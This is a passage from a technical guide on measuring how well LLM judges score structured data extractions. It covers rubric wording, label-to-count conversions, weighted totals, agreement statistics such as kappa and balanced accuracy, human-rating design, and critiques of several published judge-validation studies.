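The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would rule on one relation at a time. A judge that ruled correctly on 90% of individual relations would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), although opposite mistakes can cancel out in a count. The judges were also small or cheap models, mostly from 2024, and current models would surely do better.

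The judges did better when the extractions came as JSON, a format that puts each relation in a separate labelled item. Laskar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo extract the relations once as free text and once as JSON. They report an average improvement of about 15%. Averaged over the eight judges, exact agreement rose by about 23 percentage points on the collection covering drugs and their side effects, but by only about 4 on each of the others. In the drug collection, the free-text answers often grouped several side effects under one drug.

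Training on 500 human-labelled cases about drugs and side effects also raised the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 37% to 70% on relations between drugs and their targets. Since those cases were about a different kind of relation, the model probably learned the counting convention more than pharmacology. It is simpler to have the judge rule on each entry and to do the counting in ordinary code.

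A verdict on the whole record has the same drawback as document accuracy, because a single error can decide it. In the PET study, the judge rejects a record if even one mass is wrong. To limit this problem, the judge also names each unsupported field, proposes a corrected value and points to the evidence. Most of the proposed corrections were to quantities, because the extractor had often mixed up related experiments.

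Because of these mix-ups, a field sometimes can't be judged in isolation. A paper might report one run at 180°C with a yield of 70% and another at 190°C with a yield of 85%. If a record lists 180°C and 85%, both values appear in the paper, and only reading them together reveals that they come from different runs. When a document contains several records of the same kind, the judge needs to see enough of the record to identify which one it is checking, even if it gives a separate verdict on each field. The Larkfield schema avoids this problem because it covers a single incident, which the field descriptions can name.

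Comparing several records with a reference also requires matching each extracted record to a reference record. The string-matching program in the PET study computes a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of ten fields, averages the ten for every possible pair, and chooses the pairing with the lowest total. It then counts a pair as correct if the catalyst names are similar and the average penalty is below 0.30. A record can therefore count as correct with two fields completely wrong, since its average penalty is 0.20 if the other eight match. bin Javaid and colleagues found the judge significantly better than this program at catching errors across related experiments.

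One call to the judge can return separate verdicts on all the fields, so field-level verdicts don't require a call for each field.

### Yes or no, labels, scales and comparisons

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest to use, since it translates directly into accepting or rejecting the entry. Labels such as "partially correct" keep more information. A scale from 1 to 5 can be more precise still, but only if the judge and its users agree on what a 3 means. The judge can also compare two extractions and pick the better one.

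Baysan and colleagues tried three of these forms on the same 66 queries, which they had run through a rule-based parser and an LLM-based one. The table shows results for the smaller Gemini judge, which gave scores and pass-or-fail verdicts on the LLM-based parser's output and compared that output with the rule-based parser's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

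| Form of answer | Measured against a person by | Basic prompt | Best prompt without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 4 | rank correlation | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Better of two parses | agreement (kappa) | 77% (0.64) | 88% (0.81) |
| Pass or fail | agreement (kappa) | 74% (0.28) | 94% (0.86) |

Pass or fail judgments aren't always easy, since the 74% agreement with the basic prompt was not far above chance. The table doesn't prove that scores are the worst form, because a correlation can't be compared directly with a rate of agreement.

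The best figures also somewhat overstate how well the judge agrees with people. Baysan and colleagues improved the prompts by studying the judge's mistakes on the 66 queries and adding examples to address them, so those queries were no longer a fresh test. When they moved to 600 common queries in six categories, the pass-or-fail prompt's verdicts matched people's on only 40% of queries about vehicle parts. Another revision raised this to 94%, but those queries had guided the revision. People also produced the labels for the 600 queries by correcting the judge's own drafts, which would tend to raise agreement.

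Judges may also use only a small part of a scale. In *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* (Litvak, Kostin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini scored seven extracted sections of 1,000 Russian court decisions from 1 (failed extraction) through 3 (partial success) to 5 (complete success). Its scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with legal experts' ratings.

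With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the experts' average ranged from 0.62 for the court's evaluation of the evidence to 0.95 for the final decision. The judge's averages for the seven sections all fell between 0.83 and 0.87, so its scores barely distinguished the much worse sections from the better ones. The experts' ratings were fairly consistent, so disagreement among them doesn't explain this. The model may have been too weak, but the vague anchors (the descriptions attached to the scores) probably contributed. For example, "partial success" could mean that one minor argument is missing or that half the section is.

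Comparisons don't require defining what a score of 3 means, and they work well for choosing between two prompts or two extractors, but they don't show whether the winner is good enough to use. Baysan and colleagues partly solved this by adding a fourth answer to "A", "B" and "same", for cases where neither parse reflects the query. The order of the two extractions also has to vary, since a judge's choice can depend on position. The judge's prompt needs to include the record's purpose, since some users want a fuller extraction and others a more cautious one.

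### Labels and what they count as

Labels are often the best compromise for extraction because each can correspond to a particular kind of error. *From archive to resource* uses six labels and converts them to counts as follows.

| Label | When it applies | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the value means the same as the curated one | true positive |
| Partially correct | the value matches the curated one in part | true positive |
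| Incorrect | the value differs from the curated one | false positive |
| Not extracted | there is a curated value but no extracted one | false negative |
| No curation and not extracted | neither value exists | true negative |
| No curation and extracted | there is an extracted value but no curated one | false positive |

The last three labels depend only on which values are empty, so ordinary code could assign them. The printed judge prompt, which comes from Bayer's half of the project, covers only the first three.

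How labels are converted to counts affects the scores as much as the labels do. This scheme counts a wrong value as a false positive but not a false negative, although the right value is missing from the record. The Larkfield extraction then has six true positives, two false positives and two false negatives. Its recall is 6/8, or 0.75, instead of the 0.60 calculated earlier, and its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The string-matching program in the PET study counts a failed match as both a false positive and a false negative, which would give a recall of 0.60. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study counts wrong values.

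### Writing the criteria

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, has a useful standard for rubric items. Each item should be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and should test only one thing. An item such as "The dates and amounts are accurate" fails because it tests several entries at once. If one date is wrong, the judge has to decide whether the item as a whole is met.

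The answers also have to cover every case. In Baysan and colleagues' rubric, a parse passes if it "meets all correctness criteria" and fails if it has "substantial errors or omissions". A parse with one small error fits neither description, so two judges could reasonably grade it differently. Adding "a wrong or missing filter is a substantial error, and a missing synonym is not" would settle many of these cases.

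Missing criteria are harder to notice than vague ones. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion that isn't in its rubric. For example, if the Larkfield rubric doesn't mention other incidents, a judge may reasonably accept 3,100 because that number is in the report.

A criterion's wording can also affect the judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier given the text of a criterion, but not the answer or its context, predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. That result alone doesn't show that wording affects verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. A useful check is to reword a criterion without changing its meaning and run the judge again. If many verdicts change, the wording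 is affecting them.

For a scale, the anchors should describe things that a reader could check. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for teaching programming, gives concrete descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5 and treats 2 and 4 as in between. For the "way in" field of the Larkfield schema, the anchors could be:

| Score | Vague anchor | Concrete anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | excellent | gives the method and whose access the intruder used |
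| 3 | partly correct | gives the method only |
| 1 | poor | gives neither, or gives a method that the report contradicts |

With anchors this concrete, the scale is just three labels with numbers attached. The scores between the anchors add little, and labels are easier to count. A scale makes more sense for long free text, such as a summary of the court's reasoning, which can be better or worse in many small ways.

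### Examples, quotations and undecidable cases

Examples show the judge where the boundaries between scores are, but they don't always help. In the query-parsing study, adding examples raised the correlation between the smaller judge's scores and people's scores from 0.56 to 0.79 on the rule-based parser. On the LLM-based parser, whose errors were subtler, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. Baysan and colleagues eventually used about 30 examples for pass-or-fail verdicts and found that the judge became less accurate as prompts grew longer. They got better results with a separate prompt for each category of query, so that a judge checking a car search didn't also read the rules for flats.

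The judge's examples should include borderline cases, with the reason for each verdict, and must not come from the documents it will score. Bin Javaid and colleagues apply the same restriction to their extractor, which is given one worked example from a paper other than the one it is processing.

Asking for a quotation before the verdict makes the judge look for evidence first. A model writes its answer in order, so a quotation after the verdict can only justify a decision already made. In the PET study, the judge writes two to five sentences citing numbered passages of the paper before giving its verdict. The extractor must also cite its passages, and this requirement raised its F1 from about 0.72 to 0.78. Citations may well help a judge for the same reason, though this result covers only the extractor.

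The evidence for explanations in general is weaker. Baysan and colleagues asked their judges to explain each score before giving it. The correlation with people's scores fell from 0.364 to 0.350 for one judge and rose from 0.445 to 0.461 for the other. These changes look like noise with 66 queries, but they adopted the practice anyway. A quotation has an advantage over a general explanation because a program can check whether the quoted words are in the document.

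*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines several of these measures. It first locks the rubric so that the judge interprets it the same way every time. The judge must then support its scores with evidence from the text, and a final step adjusts the scores to fit how people use the scale. Agreement with people improved in most but not all of the settings tested.

The judge should also have an "undecidable" verdict. If the Larkfield report gave 48,200 patients in one paragraph and 42,800 in another, neither "supported" nor "unsupported" would be a fair verdict on the extractor's number. With only those two options, the judge has to guess, and the results won't show which verdicts were guesses. The rubric should limit "undecidable" to specific cases, such as a contradiction in the source or unreadable text, or the judge may use it for every hard case. A person should review the undecidable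 entries, and the results should include how many there were.

Finally, the judge's answer should have a fixed format. *GIM* requires its judges to reply in a set JSON structure, which prevents failures when a program reads the verdicts. The structure can put the quotation first and the verdict second.

### Rules for nulls and partial matches

The prompt in *From archive to resource* shows how many small decisions go into a rubric. It treats an empty answer, "Not Found", "Not Reported" and "Not Available" as equivalent, but not "Not applicable". This distinction is sensible because a study without anaesthesia differs from a report that doesn't mention it. Dates can't be partially correct, so a date with the right month and year but the wrong day is incorrect. A number range is partially correct if it overlaps the reference range, so "19-24" partially matches "22-25" but not "25-27".

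Some of the prompt's rules conflict. Answers with the same meaning count as correct, but the prompt lists "28 days" and "4 weeks" as only partially correct. It also lists "intragastric" as having the same meaning as "oral gavage", but does so among its examples of partial correctness, and the paper classes "Intragastric" for "Oral Gavage" as a partial match. A judge could defend either label. The choice doesn't affect the scores in this study, but it would in a study that gave partial matches half credit.

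Rules like these tend to pile up as people find new mistakes. It helps to group them by field and to list synonyms under "correct" rather than with partial matches.

Rules can also encode a subject's conventions. The PET judge accepts standard abbreviations for chemicals but rejects abbreviations that only the paper defines, because someone searching the database wouldn't understand them. It also checks that the yield equals the conversion times the selectivity, divided by 100, though code could do this more reliably.

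### Automatic tuning

Writing and revising a rubric by hand takes time, so some teams have a second model do it. In *LLM-as-Judge Meets LLM-as-Optimizer*, one model judges extractions of chemical procedures and another rewrites the judge's prompt. The team compared the judge with experts' annotations of over 800 reaction steps, varying the prompt's structure and the temperature (how random the model's output is) to find the settings with the highest agreement at the lowest cost. The team reports good agreement and less manual work.

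Such tuning still needs human labels to identify which verdicts were wrong. It also needs a separate set of labelled cases for the final test, because a model that rewrites a prompt many times can overfit to 800 annotations, just as a person can overfit to 66 queries.

Dong and colleagues use a rubric to improve an extractor's prompts, and they adapt it by adding criteria for errors that keep recurring, such as results assigned to the wrong experiment. They allow at most three added criteria at a time and remove any that goes unused for three rounds. Extractors trained this way scored 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than those trained with a fixed rubric.

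Scores from different rounds can't be compared if the rubric changed between them. An extractor might appear to get worse only because the criteria became stricter. Dong and colleagues therefore freeze the last version of the rubric and use it to rescore the extractor from every round. Likewise, when the rubric changes for a judge in regular use, someone has to rescore the old extractions before comparing them with new ones.

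### Weighted totals

A judge's scores on several dimensions can be combined into one number. Dong and colleagues did this in the final evaluation of their extractors, on 50 catalysis papers. Two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, scored each extraction from 0 to 100 on the dimensions of two expert-designed rubrics.

| First rubric | Weight | Second rubric | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 35% | Causal linking | 30% |
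| Accuracy | 35% | Parameter alignment | 30% |
| Specificity | 20% | Mechanistic fidelity | 25% |
| Usability | 10% | Micro-macro distinction | 15% |

The second rubric scores whether the record keeps scientific claims attached to the right conditions and mechanisms, separately from basic record quality. But within each rubric, very different extractions can still get the same total. Under the first rubric, an extraction that scores 90 for coverage and 50 for accuracy gets the same total as one that scores 50 and 90, if their other scores are equal. The first extraction has most of the facts but many errors, while the second is mostly right but leaves out about half the facts.

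The effect is easy to see if we apply the same weights to the Larkfield extractions, using precision as the accuracy score and assuming a perfect usability score.

| Extractor | Coverage | Accuracy | Specificity | Usability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 75 | 83 | 100 | 73.9 |
| Cautious | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.5 |

The cautious extractor wins, although it left seven of the ten fields empty and its F1 is lower (0.46 against 0.67). It gains on specificity because it returned only easy facts and gave them in full.

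Similar totals can also hide a disagreement between judges. On the first rubric, Dong and colleagues' best extractor beat their untuned one by 4.9 points according to Terra and 4.7 according to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 gave the best extractor 10 more points for coverage, whereas Terra gave it at most 6.5 more. If these are average gains, coverage accounts for 3.5 of GPT-5.5's 4.7 points, and accuracy rose by only about 1 point. People who compared the two extractors' records for ten papers preferred the best extractor's on all ten. This supports the ranking but doesn't show what improved.

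The weights can be learned from data instead. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each help-desk dialogue and trained a small neural network to predict each human rater's overall satisfaction from the answers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the network's typical error was below 0.5, about half that of GPT-3.5's unadjusted score. The network had settings for each rater because people valued different things and used the scale differently.

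The same approach could work for extraction, but the learned weights would depend on whose ratings trained the network. The person computing average breach costs and the journalist looking for leads would teach it different trade-offs. For most purposes it is better to report the dimensions separately. If someone needs a single decision, setting a minimum for each dimension is safer than using a total. For example, a rule that requires at least 0.95 precision and 0.50 coverage would reject both Larkfield extractions, and the developer could see which minimum each one missed.

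### A rubric for the Larkfield report

The rubric below needs no reference record, so it would work on new reports if you changed the description of the incident. The judge assigns labels and gives a quotation before each verdict, and code does the arithmetic. The rubric's example comes from another invented report so that it doesn't give away an answer.

> You are checking a record of one data breach against a news report. The record covers only the breach at Larkfield Health that began in March 2026. Use only the report, not outside knowledge. Ignore differences in format, spelling and word order.
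>
> **Part A: entries.** You receive the report, one field's name and description, and one entry.
>
> 1. Copy the passage most relevant to the entry, including any words that show which incident it describes. If there is none, write NONE.
> 2. Answer SUPPORTED if the report states the value, or if the value must be true given what the report states. Otherwise answer UNSUPPORTED. Answer UNDECIDABLE only if the report contradicts itself or the text is unreadable.
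> 3. If SUPPORTED, answer ON TARGET if the value is about the 2026 breach and answers this field. Otherwise answer OFF TARGET.
> 4. If ON TARGET, answer FULL if the entry has all the detail the rules below require. Otherwise answer PARTIAL.
>
> **Part B: fields.** You receive the report and one field's name and description, but not the record.
>
> 1. Copy the passage that answers the field for the 2026 breach, or write NONE.
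> 2. Answer PRESENT, ABSENT or UNDECIDABLE.
>
> **Rules for particular fields**
>
> - Names: a short form that clearly identifies the same organisation is FULL.
> - Dates: a date that the report neither states nor implies is UNSUPPORTED. A correct month without the day is PARTIAL.
> - Numbers and amounts: "1.9 million" and "1,900,000" are the same. A correctly rounded figure is PARTIAL.
> - Way in: FULL requires both the method and whose access the intruder used.
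> - Data taken: in Part A, judge each item as a separate entry. In Part B, list every item the report gives.
>
> **Example.** Report: "Norvane Bank lost 900 customer records in May. A leak in 2021 exposed 12,000." The record is about the breach in May. Field: people affected. Entry: 12,000. Passage: "A leak in 2021 exposed 12,000." Answer: SUPPORTED, OFF TARGET.

Code then removes nulls from Part A and computes the scores:

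- Faithfulness is the number of SUPPORTED entries divided by the number of SUPPORTED and UNSUPPORTED entries.
- Relevance is the number of ON TARGET entries divided by the number of SUPPORTED entries.
- Specificity is the number of FULL entries divided by the number of ON TARGET entries.
- Coverage is the number of PRESENT fields with an ON TARGET entry divided by the number of PRESENT fields.

For "data taken", another call matches the items from Part B with those in the record, using each item at most once. The code drops duplicates before scoring, and the field counts as covered only if no item is missing. A null in a field marked ABSENT counts as a correct null. A person reviews any entry marked UNDECIDABLE, as well as any entry marked ON TARGET in an ABSENT field, because the judge's two labels then contradict each other.

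On the Larkfield record, the judge should mark all ten fields PRESENT in Part B. In Part A, it should rate the organisation, the three dates and the system entered as SUPPORTED, ON TARGET and FULL. It should rate the other five fields as follows.

| Field | Extractor's output | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | password stolen by phishing | SUPPORTED, ON TARGET, PARTIAL |
| People affected | 3,100 | SUPPORTED, OFF TARGET |
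| Expected cost | $2.4 million | UNSUPPORTED |
| Data taken | null | none in Part A |
| Investigating firm | null | none in Part A |

These labels give faithfulness of 7/8, relevance of 6/7, specificity of 5/6 and coverage of 6/10, which match the earlier hand count.

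## Checking the judge against human ratings

A judge that follows the Larkfield rubric should reject the 3,100 patients and the $2.4 million, but only a test can show whether a given model follows the rubric across hundreds of reports. The usual test is to have people rate a sample of entries under the same rubric and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Many studies report the share of entries on which the people and the judge agree, but that share can be high even if the judge never catches an error.

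### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

If people rate 100 entries and find 90 correct and 10 wrong, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them on 90% of the entries.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). The expected agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. Here the people accept 90% of entries and the judge accepts 100%, so they would agree on 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% even if their verdicts were unrelated. The observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

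Sensitivity is the share of correct entries that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong entries that it rejects. A judge that accepts every entry has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A judge that wrongly rejects 9 of 90 correct entries but catches 8 of 10 wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8.

| | Accepts everything | Catches most errors |
|---|---|---|
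| Agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity | 90/90 = 1.00 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0/10 = 0.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Anyone choosing by agreement would pick the useless judge. Choosing by kappa avoids this mistake, but kappa changes with the share of wrong entries in the sample. The next table shows the second judge on three samples, with the same sensitivity and specificity on each.

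| Wrong entries in the sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21 |

A low kappa may therefore mean only that the extractor made few errors. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, leaves kappa out for this reason and reports two alternatives that are less sensitive to lopsided samples, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. (For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus one.) But they are unsuitable here because the judge that accepts everything would still score high, with a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89.

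Sensitivity and specificity are better to report because they separate the two kinds of mistake and don't depend on how many entries are wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two when a single number is needed, because of how the judge's mistakes affect comparisons between systems. The measured difference between two extractors' error rates equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the second judge above, that factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 7. With the judge that accepts everything, it would be measured as zero. The two rates can also be used to correct a reported score.

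Collot and colleagues give a real case with 1,000 items, 83 of them bad. One judge caught 63 of the bad items and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). The first is the better choice for comparing systems. For filtering a database, the choice depends on whether catching 16 more bad items is worth throwing out or reviewing 64 more good ones.

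In a simulation, Collot and colleagues also found that choosing a judge by balanced accuracy yielded the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 1, which makes half of the judges worse than guessing, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be among realistic judges.

### Drawing the sample

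Only wrong entries count towards specificity, so a sample needs enough of them. If a judge catches 8 of 10 wrong entries, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, which is too wide to be much use. If it catches 40 of 50, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. If a tenth of the extractor's entries are wrong, a random sample needs about 500 entries to include 50 wrong ones.

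Sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as difficult fields or the output of weaker extractors, reduces the number of entries people need to check. Sampling more heavily from the judge's own rejections distorts the result unless the analysis allows for it. Suppose the second judge above rates 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. It accepts 830 and rejects 170, and people then check 100 from each group. They will find about 47 wrong entries among the rejected ones and two or three among the accepted ones. Without a correction, specificity appears to be about 0.95 instead of 0.80, and sensitivity about 0.65 instead of 0.90.

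Weighting each sampled entry by the number of entries it represents, 8.3 for accepted and 1.7 for rejected, corrects the bias. But the corrected specificity still depends on those two or three wrong entries among the accepted ones, so people need to check many more accepted entries than rejected ones. Planting errors can also add wrong entries, though a judge may spot artificial errors more easily than real ones.

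A small or easy sample can make a judge look better than it is. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting 30 descriptive fields from papers that introduce datasets. To choose a judge for the longer fields, it compared six models with human ratings on 60 entries. GLM-5 had the highest kappa, 0.89. Its kappa was 0.71 on the same entries after changes to the rubric and corrections to the reference, and 0.66 on 200 further entries, which included extra difficult cases.

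They split the 60 entries into two halves to see whether the choice was stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on one half, with 0.90, and came last on the other, with 0.74. With only 30 entries per half, a few verdicts are enough to reorder the candidates.

The sample for coverage has to include nulls as well as entries, because returned entries alone can't show whether the judge detects omissions. For each null, people read the document to see whether it gives a value for the field. The figure to report is the share of real omissions that the judge flags. In the Larkfield record both nulls are omissions, so a judge that flagged only "investigating firm" would have found one of two.

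### Rating without seeing the judge's verdicts

At least two people should rate all or much of the sample. They should have the same instructions and text as the judge, and they shouldn't see each other's ratings or the judge's. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, followed most of this design. One expert labelled 320 responses using the judge's instructions, and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

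Collecting human ratings to check a judge can take only hours. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each spent six hours checking the names and dates marked in 500 sentences, using the same prompt as the model judges. They agreed on 414 sentences, a kappa of 0.66, and settled the other 86 by discussion before anyone compared the judges' ratings with theirs.

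Hiding the judge's verdicts matters because people tend to go along with a suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggested labels on screen and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed, and models scored significantly higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. The suggestions didn't save time. On one dataset the average time per excerpt rose from 54 seconds to between 66 and 91, although part of the increase came from an extra question about the suggestions. People are probably less suggestible about a date or an amount than about the theme of a conversation.

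Still, there is evidence of the same effect in extraction. Arda and colleagues built their reference by having people correct records that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had filled in. They then repeated the work on 10 papers, starting from GPT-5.4's records instead. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 against the original reference to 0.930 against the new one, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The ranking of the other systems barely changed. Correcting a model's draft is therefore a reasonable way to build a reference, as long as nobody uses the reference to score the model that wrote the draft.

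When raters disagree, a third person can decide, or the raters can discuss the entry and agree on a verdict. The original ratings are still worth keeping, because the agreement between people shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In the study of user disagreement, the judge's kappa with the expert on one label was only 0.52, but the two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies, but that isn't a suitable target for every task, because some tasks are much more ambiguous than others.

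Arda and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 200 difficult entries. Two authors rated each entry as correct, partially correct or not correct, and a third settled the 56 cases where they differed. The judge matched the final verdict on 71.5% of entries, and the two raters had matched each other on 72.0%. Weighted kappa was 0.66 for the judge and 0.74 for the raters. This measure penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so calling a wrong entry correct counts four times as much as calling it partially correct. Because the agreement rates were nearly equal, the judge's lower kappa probably means that its disagreements were larger than the raters'. The judge was more lenient than the final verdict in 45 of its 57 disagreements.

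That comparison slightly favours the judge, because a settled verdict contains fewer slips than one person's rating and so is easier to agree with. Comparing the judge with each rater separately avoids the problem.

### Results for each dimension and field

An overall agreement rate can hide fields on which the judge does poorly. In the same 200 entries, the judge agreed with the human raters on all 10 entries about the annotators' demographics, but on only 4 of 10 about how the dataset's makers handled missing data. Ten entries per field are too few to distinguish 7 matches from 6, but enough to show that these two fields need different treatment.

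Low agreement sometimes comes from the schema, and a better judge wouldn't fix it. When Arda and colleagues had people check the "publisher" field, agreement was slightly worse than chance (an AC1 of −0.09), because some people took the publisher to be the website hosting the dataset, others the venue of the paper, and others the authors' institution. A better field description would help here.

It also helps to tabulate which verdicts the judge confuses with which. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) did this for 521 fields of bibliographic references, on which a judge and a person agreed 80.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.67). The systematic disagreements were over the type of publication and the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), which differs between a preprint and its published version. A rule for each field would probably remove many of these disagreements.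 Replacing the judge's verdicts with the person's changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. String matching had already settled 94.1% of all fields, so the judge's mistakes affected the total much less than they could have if it had decided every entry.

### MatrAIx: high agreement on a lenient measure

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the larger comparisons of model judges and people on extracted records. It describes a system for testing products on simulated users, some of them based on real people. A record has up to 1,290 fields, such as age bracket, profession and tolerance for risk, filled in from sources such as Wikipedia biographies and Amazon reviews.

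Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rated 1,000 of these records from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Claim validity:** whether each filled field is defensible, given its value, evidence and description.
- **No over-claiming:** whether any field has a value without a plausible basis.
- **Coverage:** whether the record omits an important attribute that was clearly available in the source.
- **Internal consistency:** whether the fields contradict each other.
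- **Fidelity:** whether the record is good enough for role-playing the source person.

Six people rated 100 records on the same dimensions, and each person rated all 100. The sources were in the same proportions as in the full set: 50 records from Wikipedia, 25 from a Stack Overflow survey of programmers, 20 from Amazon and 5 from a study called PRISM. The Stack Overflow records are a strange inclusion because fixed rules, rather than a language model, had converted the survey answers into fields.

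The judges' average scores in the table are for all 1,000 records. The other columns are for the 100 records that people rated. "Within one" is the share of comparisons in which two scores differ by at most one point. The judges' scores are compared with the average of the six human scores.

| Dimension | Human average | GPT-5.5 average | Claude average | Two people within one | GPT-5.5 within one | Claude within one |
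|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim validity | 4.11 | 3.43 | 3.94 | 99.1% | 69.0% | 92.0% |
| No over-claiming | 3.77 | 3.53 | 3.65 | 92.2% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Coverage | 4.22 | 4.47 | 4.03 | 97.1% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Internal consistency | 4.54 | 3.61 | 3.93 | 98.6% | 55.0% | 92.0% |
| Fidelity | 4.04 | 3.83 | 4.11 | 99.1% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.77 | 3.93 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% |

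Li and colleagues take these results as support for the quality of the extraction. The human scores support it somewhat, but we can learn little about the judges from the agreement figures.

However, 84.7% of the human scores were 4 or 5. A judge that answered 4 every time without reading anything would be within one point of the human average unless that average was below 3. The six people were nearly always within a point of each other, so an average below 3 generally requires at least five of them to give a 3 or less. Only 15.3% of all scores were that low, so at most about 19% of the averages can be below 3. This judge would therefore be within one point at least 81% of the time, which beats GPT-5.5's 79.2%. It might also beat Claude's 93.8%, since the true share of averages below 3 is probably much smaller than 19%.

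Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is generous on a five-point scale, even when scores are more spread out. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's five-level scores were within one level of the experts' 98.5% of the time but matched them exactly only 66.7% of the time. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two legal experts rated how general an extracted issue was, and their scores were within one level of each other 92.9% of the time and identical 64.3% of the time. The study of scientific laws also reports a weighted kappa of 0.84 for the judge, which is within the range for pairs of experts. MatrAIx gives neither exact agreement nor kappa for its judges. A more useful test would be to take the records that people scored 3 or lower on a dimension and count how many the judge also scored 3 or lower.

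The coverage result has a deeper problem. If the paper's description of the judges' prompts is complete, the judges saw the extracted record and the rubric but not the source text, so they could only guess at coverage. The record includes evidence for the fields it fills, but that evidence doesn't show what the record left out. The human raters saw the source text where it was available.

The judges agreed with each other most on coverage, where their scores were within one point on 99.2% of the 1,000 records. Coverage was also among the dimensions where they agreed most with people. The most likely explanation is that everyone gave high scores, the people because they found few omissions and the judges because a long, detailed record looks complete. We can't tell from these figures whether either judge would notice a missing fact.

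Internal consistency, where GPT-5.5 did worst, may have the opposite explanation. The judges saw every field of the record, while people saw a filtered table. Because of this difference, the study can't show whether GPT-5.5 was marking down real contradictions that people couldn't see or was too harsh.

### The Spanish news study: approval of the judge's scores

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge Models for 5W1H Extraction Evaluation* (Cassola-Bacallao, Morales-Donaire et al., 2026) reports much higher figures. The extractions identify the who, what, when, where, why and how of Spanish news articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored 319 extractions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and faithfulness. Journalists accepted 99.79% of Claude's scores, 98.64% of Gemini's and 98.07% of GPT-4.1's.

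The journalists received the article, the extraction, and the judge's score with its explanation, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the score. An answer of 4 or 5 counted as acceptance. The 99.79% figure therefore measures how often they accepted a score after reading the judge's explanation for it. They never scored the extractions themselves. If they had, they would almost certainly have matched the judge's score less often.

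The journalists' acceptance of scores is a loose test of a judge's accuracy. In this study, they accepted at least 98% of each judge's scores, even though the judges often differed about which extractions were better (their scores had rank correlations of only 0.52 to 0.68 with each other). If one judge gives an extraction a 4 and another gives it a 5, a reader can reasonably accept both. In that case, acceptance doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

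The weighted kappa of 0.67 measures how similarly two journalists rated their agreement with the judges' scores on 100 extractions. It doesn't measure the judges' accuracy or their agreement with the experts. The sample excluded extractions that had received a score of 1, and the two journalists are co-authors of the study, as Cassola-Bacallao and colleagues acknowledge.

The journalists also rated the judges' explanations. They agreed on 97% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.39. Both had rated almost every explanation "precise and useful", so the agreement expected by chance was 95.08%, and (97.0 − 95.08) / (100 − 95.08) is 0.39. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean that the journalists were careless, but the sample had too few bad explanations to show whether they could recognize one.

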